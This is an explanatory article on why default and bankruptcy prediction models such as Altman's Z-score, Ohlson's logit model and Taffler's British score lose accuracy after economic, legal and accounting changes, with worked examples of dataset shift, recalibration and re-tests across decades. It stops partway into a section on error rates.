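# How credit and bankruptcy prediction models fail when the economy changes

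## How default prediction works and what a regime shift changes

Default prediction uses statistical models to estimate which borrowers, companies or banks will fail to repay what they owe. Researchers and lenders have built such models since the 1960s. Banks use them to approve or refuse loans, set money aside for losses and work out how much capital they must hold. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, put outstanding US consumer credit at more than $5 trillion in 2023, and scoring models played an important part in approving it.

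Every default prediction model is fitted to a regime, a period in which the economy, the law and the behaviour of lenders and borrowers are stable enough for one model to describe. Recessions end regimes, and so can a new bankruptcy law, a change in accounting rules or a fall in house prices. A model fitted to the old regime still produces estimates afterwards, but they can be wrong in several ways.

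### Building the formula

To build a default model, an analyst collects past borrowers' characteristics at one date and records who had defaulted by a later date, usually one or two years on. The characteristics are income, card balances and missed payments for consumers, or ratios such as debts to assets for companies. Consumer lenders often define default as falling 90 days behind within 24 months, while for companies it usually means a bankruptcy filing or insolvency.

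A fitted formula then links the characteristics to the outcome. The early bankruptcy models used linear discriminant analysis, which produces a weighted sum of the characteristics. The weights are those that put the average scores of failed and surviving firms as far apart as possible, relative to the spread of scores inside each group. Most lenders now use the logit model (logistic regression), which gives a probability of default *p* directly:

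ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are the characteristics and the b's are coefficients. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of default: a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one default for every four repayments. Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Software picks the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. If a recent missed payment has a coefficient of 0.7, for example, it roughly doubles a borrower's odds of default, whatever their other characteristics, because e^0.7 is about 2. The constant b₀ sets the baseline odds for all borrowers.

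Lenders usually rescale the result into a scorecard, in which a higher score means a lower chance of default. In *Good practice in retail credit scorecard assessment*, Hand (2004) describes how the lender computes a score, compares it with a threshold and acts on the comparison.

A model can predict default from characteristics that don't cause it. Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring practitioner, points out in *Comment* that the inputs only correlate with the outcome, and that much of what determines the outcome happens after the application, including how the lender handles the account and the state of the economy. The coefficients therefore reflect how the characteristics were correlated with default under the conditions of the period used to fit the model.

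### Ranking, calibration and the cut-off

A default model has two important properties, and it can lose one while keeping the other. The first is ranking, or discrimination, which is how well the model assigns higher risk to borrowers who will default than to those who will not. It is usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Many lenders quote a Gini coefficient or accuracy ratio, which is twice the AUC minus one.

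Calibration is how closely predicted default rates match actual ones. If a lender makes 1,000 loans with an estimated risk of 5% each, about 50 should default. Halving every estimate in a portfolio doesn't change the order of borrowers, so the AUC stays the same, but the lender now expects half the losses. Conversely, a model that gave every borrower the average default rate would predict the portfolio's total number of defaults correctly but have an AUC of 0.5.

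To make a decision, the lender needs a cut-off, and any cut-off produces two kinds of mistake. A Type I error is a firm or borrower that fails after the model classed it as healthy, and a Type II error is one that survives after the model classed it as likely to fail. A stricter cut-off reduces Type I errors but increases Type II errors. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of either. If 1% of firms fail in a year, a model that classes every firm as healthy is right 99% of the time but identifies none of the failures.

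The two mistakes also differ in cost. A Type I error can lose the lender the loan itself, while a Type II error loses the profit on a good customer. Hand gives the cut-off that minimises the total. Expressed as a probability of default, the lender should refuse anyone whose risk exceeds

c_G / (c_B + c_G)

where c_B is the cost of accepting a bad customer and c_G the cost of refusing a good one. If a default costs ten times as much as a lost good customer, the cut-off is 1/11, or 9.1%. The rule needs a probability and not just a position in a queue, so it works only as well as the model's calibration.

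Hand also constructed an example, with invented numbers, that shows why a ranking measure alone is a poor guide to losses. A lender accepts 65.3% of applicants in each of two periods. In the earlier period, 10% of applicants are bad and 4.7% of accepted customers default. In the later period, 21.1% of applicants are bad, their scores bunch more tightly, and 12.3% of accepted customers default. The default rate among accepted customers is 2.6 times as high in the later period, yet the Gini coefficient for those customers, the usual measure of quality, doubles from 0.32 to 0.64.

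### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for a borrower's characteristics and Y for the outcome, default or survival. The borrowers a builder collects follow a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of the two. It splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(X) is the mix of borrowers. P(Y | X) is the default rate among borrowers with given characteristics, which is what a default model estimates. P(Y) is the overall default rate, and P(X | Y) is the mix of characteristics among defaulters and among survivors. Machine-learning researchers call any change in the joint distribution a dataset shift, and *Shift Happens* (2021) classifies shifts by which of these distributions has changed.

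In a covariate shift, the mix of borrowers changes, but borrowers with given characteristics default as often as before. *Key Issues in Developing Commercial Credit Default Models* (Rutner, 2015), by an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, gives a simple example. Half of a bank's loans are in a segment with a 1% chance of default and half in a segment with a 0.5% chance, so the portfolio's default rate is 0.75%. Management then raises the safer segment's share to 75%. The portfolio's rate falls to 0.625%, though no borrower has become safer. A model that includes the segment as an input predicts the new rate correctly, while a model that omits it looks unstable for no economic reason.

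Covariate shift is in principle the mildest of the three, but the model can be inaccurate for new borrowers if few past cases like them were available when it was built. The AUC can also fall while every estimated probability remains correct, because similar borrowers are harder to rank by risk. Lenders commonly monitor the mix of borrowers with the population stability index, which measures how far the distribution of scores or inputs has moved since the model was built.

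A base-rate shift raises or lowers default odds for everyone by a similar factor. A recession that hurts careful and careless borrowers in the same proportion would do this. In the textbook version, which the literature calls prior probability shift, P(Y) changes while defaulters and survivors keep their old profiles. Bayes' theorem shows why all the odds then move together:

odds of default given X = [ P(default) / P(survival) ] × [ P(X | default) / P(X | survival) ]

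The right-hand bracket, which holds the information the characteristics give about a borrower, does not change. The left-hand bracket changes by the same amount for every borrower, so in a logit model the shift affects only the constant b₀, and the other coefficients remain correct.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between borrowers' characteristics and default. Suppose a lender's records show that oil workers have high wages and rarely default. The oil price then collapses, layoffs fall mostly on oil workers, and they become risky borrowers. Changing b₀ cannot fix the model because it now ranks borrowers in the wrong order, and a new b₀ leaves that order the same. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example of concept shift. The Lucas critique in economics is a related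 warning that relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

The boundaries between types of shift are not firm, because the type depends partly on how the model's builder measured the inputs. The same paper's example of covariate shift is a rise in wages that gradually makes a model based on income less accurate. If people earn more in real terms and a given income still means the same thing, this is covariate shift. But if wages rise with prices, a household earning $40,000 is worse off than one that earned the same amount ten years earlier, so the relation between income and default has changed.

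In *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), Wang, a model validator at Citigroup, proposes a way to tell whether a model's ranking got worse because of covariate shift, a change in the mix of borrowers, or because the relation between borrower characteristics and default changed. The validator reweights the old sample until its mix of borrowers matches the new one, then recomputes the ranking measure. If the reweighted figure falls to the level of the new period, the mix explains the decline. Any remaining gap points to a change in the relation.

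### When everyone's odds double

For example, a lender has three groups of 1,000 loans, and its frozen model, which still uses its original coefficients, predicts default rates of 2%, 5% and 20% for them. A pure base-rate shift then doubles every borrower's odds of default.

| Predicted rate | Predicted odds | Doubled odds | Actual rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
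| 2% | 0.020 | 0.041 | 3.9% | 20 | 39 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 9.5% | 50 | 95 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.500 | 33.3% | 200 | 333 |

The three groups stay in the same order of risk. If defaulters and survivors each keep their old profiles, the AUC does not change. If the lender instead keeps the three groups equal in size, the AUC rises only from 0.744 to 0.748. But the lender planned for 270 defaults and gets 468, or 73% more, so its provisions and prices are too low.

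With the 9.1% cut-off from the earlier cost example, the middle group was worth lending to at a 5% default rate but is not at 9.5%. The frozen model still predicts 5%, so the lender also keeps approving these loans at a loss while the model's ranking statistics still look good.

Recalibration, the simpler repair, adjusts only the predicted level. Here it means doubling the odds by adding ln 2, about 0.69, to the constant. Concept shift requires a larger repair, re-estimation, which refits the coefficients of the same variables on newer data. Doubling the probabilities instead of the odds would be a mistake, because it would move the 20% group to 40% and a borrower at 60% to 120%. *The art of probability-of-default curve calibration* (Tasche, 2012) makes a similar objection to the popular practice of scaling all default probabilities by one constant.

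The same arithmetic corrects for a sample that doesn't match the population's failure rate. Company failures are rare, so researchers often fit a model on equal numbers of failed and surviving firms. If 2% of firms in the population fail, they have to multiply the model's odds of failure by 0.02/0.98, so a firm with a 50% risk in the sample has a 2% risk in the population.

Real changes rarely fit any one of these assumptions exactly. Tasche tested several of them on S&P's corporate ratings, using the rating grade as X. Of the companies S&P rated, 3.99% defaulted in 2009 and 1.14% in 2010. If only the mix of grades had changed, each grade would have kept its 2009 default rate, and the forecast for 2010 would be 4.32%. Assuming instead that each grade kept its 2009 power to separate defaulters from survivors gave 5.38%, even further from the actual rate.

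The odds of default also fell unevenly across grades. In the lowest grade, CCC to C, the default rate fell from 48.4% to 22.3%, about a threefold drop in the odds. In grade B it fell from 10.0% to 0.7%, about a sixteenfold drop, though this estimate is rough because only three B-rated companies defaulted in 2010. Tasche also suspected that S&P had been too harsh in 2009, when downgrades outnumbered upgrades by four to one, which would mean that the grades themselves had changed meaning.

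Predicted default rates can also stay too high or too low for far longer than a year. Forest, Chawla and Aguais, in *Biased benchmarks*, found that the long-run average default rates of S&P and Moody's overstated the risk of nonfinancial companies over the whole of 2003–13.

### Late outcomes and missing applicants

A lender cannot detect a change in P(Y | X) on the day it happens. Defaults are visible when they occur, but a borrower with a 24-month loan can still default in month 23, so the lender can confirm a good customer only when the loan ends. For this reason, Hand calls scorecards "out of date as soon as they are implemented". According to Gayler, it usually takes at least a year for enough defaults to appear, and collecting applications across the seasons, preparing the data and installing the model add more time. As a result, the oldest data are commonly three years old when the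 lender starts using the model. Lenders commonly use the model for another three years, and sometimes for more than five.

Hand's *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) uses data on 92,258 customers who took 24-month unsecured loans from a large British bank between 1993 and 1997. About 8.9% turned out bad. A classification rule fitted just before the period, with its coefficients fixed, made more errors as time went on, even though these were not recession years. Because the coefficients were fixed, the extra errors must have come from a change in the customers or their behaviour, but they don't show which kind of shift occurred.

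In a second test, Hand fitted a simple linear rule and a more elaborate decision tree to alternate customers among the first 5,000, then applied both to customers up to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its lead had mostly faded by around the 40,000th customer. The bank could not have used either model until about then, because it had to wait two years for the outcomes of the first 5,000.

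Lenders also never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues measured the resulting error using a sample of loans that the consumer lender Monedo had approved at random. The scorecard's AUC was about 0.80, and estimates based only on accepted customers missed its true AUC on that sample by about 0.12. Their own method, which adds rejected applicants with estimated outcomes, missed by 0.011. The error was larger in a simulation, where tests on accepted customers suggested that 1.4% of those the model would approve were bad risks, while the true figure was about 21%.

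Adding inferred outcomes for rejected applicants to the training data raised the AUC at Monedo from 0.798 to 0.817, but better testing helped more. The missing outcomes matter most when a lender loosens its standards, because it then accepts people whose repayment it has never observed. Similarly, if a bank cuts the credit limits of existing customers its model marks as risky, fewer of them may default, and the bank cannot then tell whether the model was wrong or the lower limits prevented defaults.

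### Testing on a later period

Builders usually check a model on a hold-out sample, a random part of the data that they did not use to fit it. This catches overfitting, where the formula matches chance features of the borrowers it was fitted to. It cannot catch a regime shift, because both parts of the data come from the same months and share the same joint distribution. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* quotes the scoring specialist Hoadley, who said of the test sample that "it is usually a random sample of the current population", although it is meant to represent a future one.

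An out-of-time test uses borrowers from after the fitting period. The builder might fit a model on the 2015 vintage, meaning all loans issued that year, and test it on the 2018 vintage. Rutner recommends this form of validation because the result reflects whatever changed in between. In *Development and validation of credit scoring models*, Glennon, Kiefer and colleagues tested US bankcard models on other borrowers from the same period and on later borrowers, and measured accuracy as well as separation.

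An out-of-time test only shows how a model performs under the conditions of the later period. If a model fitted on 2015 loans passes on 2018 loans, the lender still doesn't know how it would do in a recession, because those three years were calm. Regulators leave much of the choice of tests to banks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued jointly in April 2026, mentions out-of-time testing as one option among several and sets no enforceable standard. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin withdrew that agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

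A model's overall error rate after a recession or a change of law explains little about why it failed. A lender needs to know whether the change was in the mix of borrowers, the general level of default, or the relationship between borrowers' characteristics and default. It also matters whether the model became worse at ranking borrowers by risk, at estimating their probability of default, or both.

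## Altman's and Ohlson's bankruptcy models re-tested in later decades

Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, published the Z-score, a formula for predicting company bankruptcy, in 1968. The accounting researcher James Ohlson published a logit model for the same purpose, the O-score, in 1980. Both rely mainly on figures from a company's annual accounts, and analysts and academics still use them. Researchers have tested the original coefficients on American companies from the late 1960s to 2022, an unusually long record for models with fixed coefficients.

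### Altman's Z-score

Altman (2000) explains in *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies* that he built his formula from 33 American manufacturers that filed for bankruptcy between 1946 and 1965, paired with 33 surviving manufacturers of similar size in the same industries. The survivors had assets of between $1 million and $25 million, so the sample included no large companies. He chose the five of 22 candidate ratios that together best predicted bankruptcy, and used discriminant analysis to set their weights.

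The table gives the weights and the average ratios of the two groups, taken from the last accounts before each failure. It also shows the score of an invented company with assets of $100 million, liabilities of $40 million and shares worth $80 million. Working capital is current assets minus current liabilities, and retained earnings are the profits a company has kept over its whole life.

| Ratio | Weight | Failed firms | Surviving firms | Invented company | Points |
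|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working capital / total assets | 1.2 | −0.06 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Retained earnings / total assets | 1.4 | −0.63 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Earnings before interest and taxes / total assets | 3.3 | −0.32 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Market value of shares / total liabilities | 0.6 | 0.40 | 2.48 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Sales / total assets | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Z-score | | −0.29 | 5.02 | | 3.39 |

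A higher Z-score means a lower risk of bankruptcy. A cut-off of 2.675 gave the fewest errors in Altman's original sample, so the invented company, which scores above it, counts as healthy. All the errors fell between 1.81 and 2.99, a range Altman called the zone of ignorance.

At the 2.675 cut-off, Altman's formula correctly classed 31 of the 33 failures and 32 of the 33 survivors, or 95% overall. That figure is too favourable because Altman chose the ratios and weights to suit those same 66 firms. But the formula also caught 24 of 25 bankrupt firms that were not used to fit it. It wrongly classed as future bankrupts 14 of 66 manufacturers that made losses in 1958 or 1961 but survived. It was also less accurate with older accounts, catching 72% of the original failures from accounts two years before bankruptcy and only 48% from accounts three years before.

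### Ohlson's logit model

Half of the companies in Altman's sample went bankrupt, while only about one in a hundred listed companies does in most years. Haber (2005), in *Assessing How Bankruptcy Prediction Models Are Evaluated*, objects that a matched sample like this sets the standard at 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and calls the design "totally useless for any practical application". Ohlson's sample was closer to real conditions, with 105 industrial companies that went bankrupt between 1970 and 1976 and 2,058 that did not.

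Ohlson's logit model multiplies each of nine characteristics by its coefficient and adds the results to a constant of −1.32. The logistic function converts the total, O, to a probability of bankruptcy. Oberhößel's master's thesis, *Validity of traditional bankruptcy prediction models during crisis periods* (2026), re-tests Altman's and Ohlson's formulas and compares Ohlson's averages with those of US companies between 1998 and 2022.

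| Characteristic | Coefficient | Survivors, 1970s | Bankrupt firms, 1970s | Survivors, 1998–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (logarithm of total assets, adjusted for prices) | −0.407 | 13.26 | 12.13 | not comparable |
| Total liabilities / total assets | 6.03 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Working capital / total assets | −1.43 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Current liabilities / current assets | 0.0757 | 0.53 | 1.32 | 1.82 |
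| Liabilities exceed assets (1 = yes, 0 = no) | −1.72 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Net income / total assets | −2.37 | 0.05 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Funds from operations / total liabilities | −1.83 | 0.28 | −0.12 | −0.38 |
| Losses in both of the last two years (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 0.285 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Change in net income, scaled from −1 to 1 | −0.521 | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.01 |

Debt matters most in Ohlson's model. If liabilities rise from 50% to 60% of assets, the odds of bankruptcy are multiplied by e^0.603, or about 1.8. The coefficient for companies whose liabilities exceed their assets is negative because it corrects the debt term, which would otherwise overstate the risk of the most indebted firms.

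Ohlson found that a cut-off of 3.8% gave the lowest sum of the two error rates, missing 12.4% of the bankrupt companies and wrongly flagging 17.4% of the others. These rates are higher than Altman's 6% and 3%, but Ohlson had to separate a few failures from a large and varied group of survivors.

### What changed after the models were fitted

Altman's failed manufacturers had filed under Chapter X of the old bankruptcy law, which usually put a trustee in charge of the company. The Bankruptcy Reform Act of 1978 replaced it with Chapter 11, under which managers normally stay in control and the company does not have to be insolvent to file. This gave managers a reason to file earlier, while their accounts still looked fairly healthy. Large companies, which had rarely failed before 1966, also began to fail more often. Altman counted at least 100 Chapter 11 filings of over $1 billion between 1978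 and 2000.

Companies also took on more debt in the 1980s. Suppose the invented manufacturer takes out a $30 million long-term loan to buy back its own shares. Its liabilities rise to $70 million, the market value of its shares falls to about $50 million, and the ratio of market value to liabilities drops from 2.0 to 0.71. Its Z-score falls from 3.39 to 2.62, below the cut-off, although its sales and operating profit are unchanged. The company is riskier than before, but once many sound companies borrow this much, a given debt ratio no longer indicates as much danger as it did in the 1950s.

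As research, software and brands became more important, company accounts also left out more of what companies owned. American companies generally have to deduct research spending from profits straight away and cannot record the results as an asset. A company with recorded assets of $100 million, liabilities of $60 million and unrecorded research worth $50 million has a debt ratio of 0.60 on paper but 0.40 with the research included. In Ohlson's formula, that difference multiplies the odds of bankruptcy by 3.3. Unrecorded obligations, such as many leases, by contrast made companies look safer. Some new accounting standards may have helped prediction, for instance by requiring companies to write down assets that had lost value.

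Losses also became common among companies that survived. In Ohlson's sample, 4% of survivors and 39% of bankrupt firms had lost money two years in a row. In 1998–2022, according to Oberhößel, 39% of survivors had done so, and the average survivor had debts of 87% of assets, close to the 91% of Ohlson's bankrupt firms.

The same change shows up in the Z-score. Because Z is a weighted sum of ratios, a group's average score can be calculated from its average ratios. The averages for Oberhößel's surviving companies give a Z of about 2.3, compared with 5.02 for Altman's survivors, so the average survivor falls below the 2.675 cut-off. Extreme values account for much of the difference. Average retained earnings were −3.41 times assets, a figure that a minority of small companies with huge accumulated losses can produce.

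### How the original formulas performed

Altman repeated the test on three later groups of failed companies, using the last accounts before bankruptcy or default. The table shows the share of failures the formula predicted with the original cut-off and with a lower one at the bottom of the zone of ignorance.

| Failed companies | Number | Caught at 2.675 | Caught at 1.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample, 1946–65 | 33 | 94% | 88% |
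| Second sample | 25 | 96% | 92% |
| 1969–75 | 86 | 82% | 75% |
| 1976–95 | 110 | 85% | 78% |
| 1997–99 | 120 | 94% | 84% |

Altman concluded that his model had kept its accuracy for more than 30 years. That is roughly true for Type I errors, the failures it misses, but Type II errors, the healthy companies it flags as failing, grew much more. By 1999 more than 20% of US industrial companies scored below 1.81, and *Corporate Distress Prediction Models in a Turbulent Economic and Basel II Environment* (Altman, 2002) put the share at up to 25%. Few of them went bankrupt within a year. Altman therefore recommended 1.81 as the more realistic cut-off, which flags fewer healthy companies but misses more failing ones.

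The average Z-score of US industrial companies rose from between 4 and 5 in 1970–95 to almost 10 in 1999, mostly because the stock market boom raised the ratio of market value to liabilities, but the median barely moved. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Bubble Valuations and Their Impact on the Z-Score Model* tested the model on more than 1,200 manufacturers with sales above $100 million. The analysts expected inflated share prices to hide companies that were about to fail, but found little sign of it.

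Two independent re-tests counted both missed bankruptcies and false alarms. In *Bankruptcy classification errors in the 1980s*, Begley, Ming and Watts (1996) found that both formulas did worse on companies of the 1980s than in their original periods. In *Twenty-five years of z-scores in the UK*, Agarwal and Taffler (2005) mainly studied a British score, but they also calculated Altman's Z for non-financial companies on the main US exchanges between 1988 and 2003. Of all these companies, 47% scored below Altman's cutoff of 2.675, while 19% of those that entered Chapter 11 scored above it.

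| Test | Type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's formula, original sample | 6% | 3% |
| Altman's formula, 1980s (Begley and colleagues) | 18.5% | 25.1% |
| Altman's formula, 1988–2003 (Agarwal and Taffler) | 19% | about 47% |
| Ohlson's formula, original sample | 12.4% | 17.4% |
| Ohlson's formula, 1980s (Begley and colleagues) | 10.8% | 26.6% |

The 47% is a share of all companies, but so few fail each year that the share among survivors is almost the same.

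In the later samples, Altman's formula misses more bankruptcies and wrongly flags more healthy companies. A uniform shift in scores could not cause both, because it would reduce one error while increasing the other, so the formula must have become worse at ranking companies by risk. The decline is smaller than it appears in the table, because the original error rates come from the firms Altman used to fit the formula and the later samples were not limited to manufacturers. Grice and Ingram (2001), in *Tests of the generalizability of Altman's bankruptcy prediction model*, also found the formula less accurate in later years and outside manufacturing.

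Ohlson's formula, by contrast, missed slightly fewer failures in the 1980s than in its original sample but flagged many more healthy companies. A general rise in predicted risk would produce part of this pattern, and a higher cut-off would undo that part. But the sum of the two error rates rose from 29.8% to 37.4%, so the formula probably also became worse at ranking companies by risk.

A low Z-score is therefore much less informative for a lender. If 1% of companies go bankrupt in a year, a company below the cut-off would have about a 24% chance of failing with the original error rates. With the 1988–2003 rates, the chance is about 1.7%, less than twice the average. Moving the cut-off to 1.81 raises it to about 4% if the formula catches 84% of failures and flags 20% of companies, as in Altman's figures for the late 1990s.

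### Did the law or the debt do the damage?

In *A re-examination of two major bankruptcy prediction models*, a 1993 thesis at the University of British Columbia, Jin tried to separate the effects of the new bankruptcy law from those of higher debt. If the law led healthier companies to file, both formulas should miss more bankruptcies, and the constant in Ohlson's model should rise because a company with the same accounts would be more likely to file. If higher debt had become normal, both formulas should flag more healthy companies, and the debt coefficient in Ohlson's model should fall. Jin tested these predictions on 99 companies that went bankrupt in the 1980s, comparing them first with 99 other companies and then with 1,980.

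Both predictions about debt held, but both about the law failed. In dataset-shift terms, Jin found no base-rate shift but did find a concept shift, because the same debt ratio now indicated less risk.

Altman's own figures support the result for missed bankruptcies. The Z-score missed 18% of the failures of 1969–75, several years before the new law, so the 18.5% that Begley and colleagues measured for the 1980s doesn't point to the law as the cause. The evidence on the constant is weaker, because Jin fixed the proportion of bankrupt companies in the sample at one in 21, whatever the proportion in the economy. The sample would look the same if the law had doubled the number of bankruptcies among all kinds of company, so the test could detect only a change in which companies filed.

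### Why new coefficients often did not help

Re-estimation is the natural fix if the relation between debt and failure has changed, but it has not worked well for these two models. Begley and colleagues re-estimated both and found that they still did worse in the 1980s than in their original periods. Ohlson's original formula performed best overall among the original and re-estimated versions of the two models. According to Agarwal and Taffler, two 2004 studies, by Hillegeist and colleagues and by Bharath and Shumway, also updated Altman's coefficients and got worse results than with the originals.

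This is surprising, because Altman had only 33 failures to work with and the later researchers had many more. Agarwal and Taffler argue that the ratios themselves have become poor measures of a company's condition, so the model builder needs to choose new ones. Oberhößel's data fit this view, because most of the difference in the ratios between failed and surviving companies has disappeared, and new weights cannot restore it. In Altman's sample, four of the five ratios differed between the two groups by far more than chance would explain. In the 1998–2022 sample, only the ratio of earnings before interest and taxes to assets differed by more than chance would, and only narrowly. The average ratio of market value to liabilities was 11.2 for survivors and 8.4 for companies a year away from bankruptcy.

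In discriminant analysis, a few companies with extreme values, such as accumulated losses many times their assets, can change the weights a great deal. Altman's small, similar manufacturers included few such cases, so a formula fitted to them may have captured the underlying pattern with less distortion. There may also be a selection effect, because analysts remember the two original formulas partly for doing well in early tests on new companies, and nobody chose the re-estimated versions for that reason.

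Oberhößel's own results were more favorable to re-estimation, except for the original Z-score, which still performed poorly. The thesis used 377 bankrupt companies, 229 for fitting and 148 for testing, and compared the five-ratio Z-score with Ohlson's model and Z″. Altman had developed Z″ for companies outside manufacturing. It omits the ratio of sales to assets, which varies widely between industries, and uses the book value of equity instead of the market value. Re-estimation brought the combined error to 30.4% for Ohlson's model and 35.2% for Z″. In Ohlson's model, the debt coefficient became much smaller, and the coefficient for two years of losses grew almost sixfold.

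These figures need some caution because the thesis is not a peer-reviewed study. The companies used to fit and test the models came from the same years, so this was not an out-of-time test. The test of Ohlson's original coefficients is also flawed because Oberhößel measured size as the logarithm of assets in millions of dollars, without Ohlson's adjustment for prices. Survivors averaged 5.1 on this measure, compared with 13.3 in Ohlson's study. With a coefficient of −0.407, that difference in units alone raises every company's predicted odds of bankruptcy more than twentyfold. This explains at least part of the original formula's poor result in the thesis, but it does not affect the re-estimated formula, whose constant adjusts to the new units.

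Oberhößel found that the re-estimated models did not do considerably worse around the dot-com bust or the 2007–2009 financial crisis, and that differences between industries were larger. But only 21 of the bankruptcies fell in the dot-com recession, 56 in the financial crisis and five in the pandemic recession of 2020. Other studies cited in the thesis did find a drop. Sung and colleagues found that the accuracy of a model built for normal conditions fell from 66.7% to 36.7% in South Korea's 1997 crisis. Duricova and colleagues (2025) compared several models before, during and after the pandemic and found that many were less accurate during it.

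Results are better when researchers change the variables as well as the coefficients. In *Financial Distress Prediction in an International Context*, Altman, Iwanicz-Drozdowska and colleagues (2017) applied Z″ to mostly private companies in 31 European and three other countries. The general formula had an accuracy of about 0.75. Fitting the coefficients to each country and adding some variables could raise accuracy above 0.90.

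### A three-variable model that lasted

Not every study has found much decay. Beaver, McNichols and Rhie reported in 2005 that a model with only three accounting variables (profits relative to assets, earnings relative to liabilities, and liabilities relative to assets) predicted American bankruptcies well from 1962 to 2002, with only a slight loss of power between the earlier and later parts of the period. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a company fails in each year of its life. Altman had used only one set of accounts from each company, whereas a hazard model uses every year in which a company survived, so it draws on far more data and doesn't need matched pairs.

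The choice of variables may also explain some of the difference. The three ratios measure profit and debt directly, while Altman's score also depends on share prices, which vary with market sentiment, and on sales, which vary with the type of business. Beaver and colleagues had expected changes in accounting to matter. New standards might have made accounts more informative, while managers' growing discretion over reported figures and the increase in unrecorded assets and obligations might have made them less so. The results suggested that the net effect was small.

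Agarwal and Taffler dispute how much Beaver and colleagues' study proves. The study used most of its forty years of data to fit the model. Its only true forward test used coefficients from 1962–93 to predict bankruptcies over the following eight years, which Agarwal and Taffler think supports only a claim about short-term prediction. That objection is fair, but most lenders rebuild their scorecards more often than every eight years. They also object that the study ignored the different costs of the two kinds of error.

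Two of the three researchers returned to the question in 2012 with a new colleague. They added companies listed on Nasdaq, which almost doubled the sample from 69,845 to 135,455 yearly observations. The three ratios still predicted bankruptcy in the expected direction, but this time the researchers found that accounting ratios had lost predictive power over the decades. They linked the decline to managers' discretion over the accounts (restated results were one sign of this), intangible assets such as research, how fully the accounts captured a company's position, and the reporting of losses.

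In each case, ratios predicted bankruptcy less well for companies with more of the characteristic. A rise in the number of research-heavy and loss-making companies can therefore lower a model's accuracy through covariate shift alone. That would also help explain why new coefficients improved Altman's Z-score so little, since the accounts no longer contained the information it needed.

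## A British company-failure score followed for twenty-five years

Altman's and Ohlson's formulas were re-tested in separate studies with different samples, so it is hard to see when each formula got worse. A British score has a continuous record. Richard Taffler built it in 1977 to assess industrial companies listed on the London Stock Exchange. Agarwal and Taffler later applied it, with the original weights, to every fully listed non-financial company with at least two years on the exchange. They calculated the scores at the end of each September from 1979 to 2003 and counted the companies that became insolvent in the next twelve months. Although Taffler was testing his own model, he and Agarwal concluded that it had deteriorated over time.

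### How the score works

Taffler calculated more than 80 ratios from the accounts of 46 failed and 46 solvent manufacturing and construction companies, then used discriminant analysis to choose four and set their weights. He built separate models for retailers and service companies.

The table applies the industrial formula to two invented companies. Each has assets of £100 million, liabilities of £50 million and a profit before tax of £5 million. Current liabilities are debts due within a year. The no-credit interval is the number of days a company could pay its running costs out of cash and money owed by customers, after setting aside enough for its current liabilities.

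| Ratio | Weight | Manufacturer | Points | Retailer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | 3.20 | | 3.20 |
| Profit before tax / current liabilities | 12.18 | 0.143 | 1.74 | 0.111 | 1.35 |
| Current assets / total liabilities | 2.50 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Current liabilities / total assets | −10.68 | 0.35 | −3.74 | 0.45 | −4.81 |
| No-credit interval (days) | 0.029 | 16.6 | 0.48 | −53.2 | −1.54 |
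| Score | | | 4.68 | | −0.55 |

A company with a score below zero counts as at risk, because its accounts look more like those of the failed group. The profit ratio provides 53% of the formula's power to separate the two groups.

### What the score caught

Over the 25 years, 227 of the listed companies became insolvent, and 214 of them (94.3%) had a negative score on their last annual accounts. Of the other 13, ten had negative scores on later interim or preliminary figures. The remaining three included Polly Peck, whose published accounts had serious problems. It reported an interim profit of £110 million seventeen days before its shares stopped trading.

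Among companies with negative scores, those with lower scores were more likely to fail. Agarwal and Taffler divided each year's negative scores into five equal groups. From the lowest-scoring group to the highest, 7.3%, 4.3%, 2.1%, 1.8% and 0.8% of companies failed within a year. The two lowest groups contained 68% of all the failures. Even companies in the highest of the five groups were about ten times as likely to fail as those with positive scores, of which 0.07% failed.

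The test counted a company as failed only if it entered administration, receivership or creditors' voluntary liquidation. Agarwal and Taffler point out that distress can take other forms, such as the financial reconstruction of the electronics company Marconi or the government rescue of British Energy. Some of the score's false alarms were therefore companies whose creditors or shareholders lost money.

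### More healthy companies flagged

The score flagged 14% of companies in 1979 and 42% in 2002. Part of the movement followed the economy, with peaks of 27% in 1983 and 32% in 1993. But the low points also rose, from 14% in 1979 to 18% in 1988 and 26% in 1997, so the upward drift began long before the sharp rise that Agarwal and Taffler date from 1997. The Bank of England's *Techniques for assessing corporate financial strength* describes a similar model, developed from research in 1978–79, that had some value for screening companies. But according to Agarwal and Taffler, that model classed more than 53% of 809 companies as potential failures in 1982, when Taffler's score flagged about 25% of its own population.

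Grouping the yearly counts into five-year periods shows what happened to both kinds of error.

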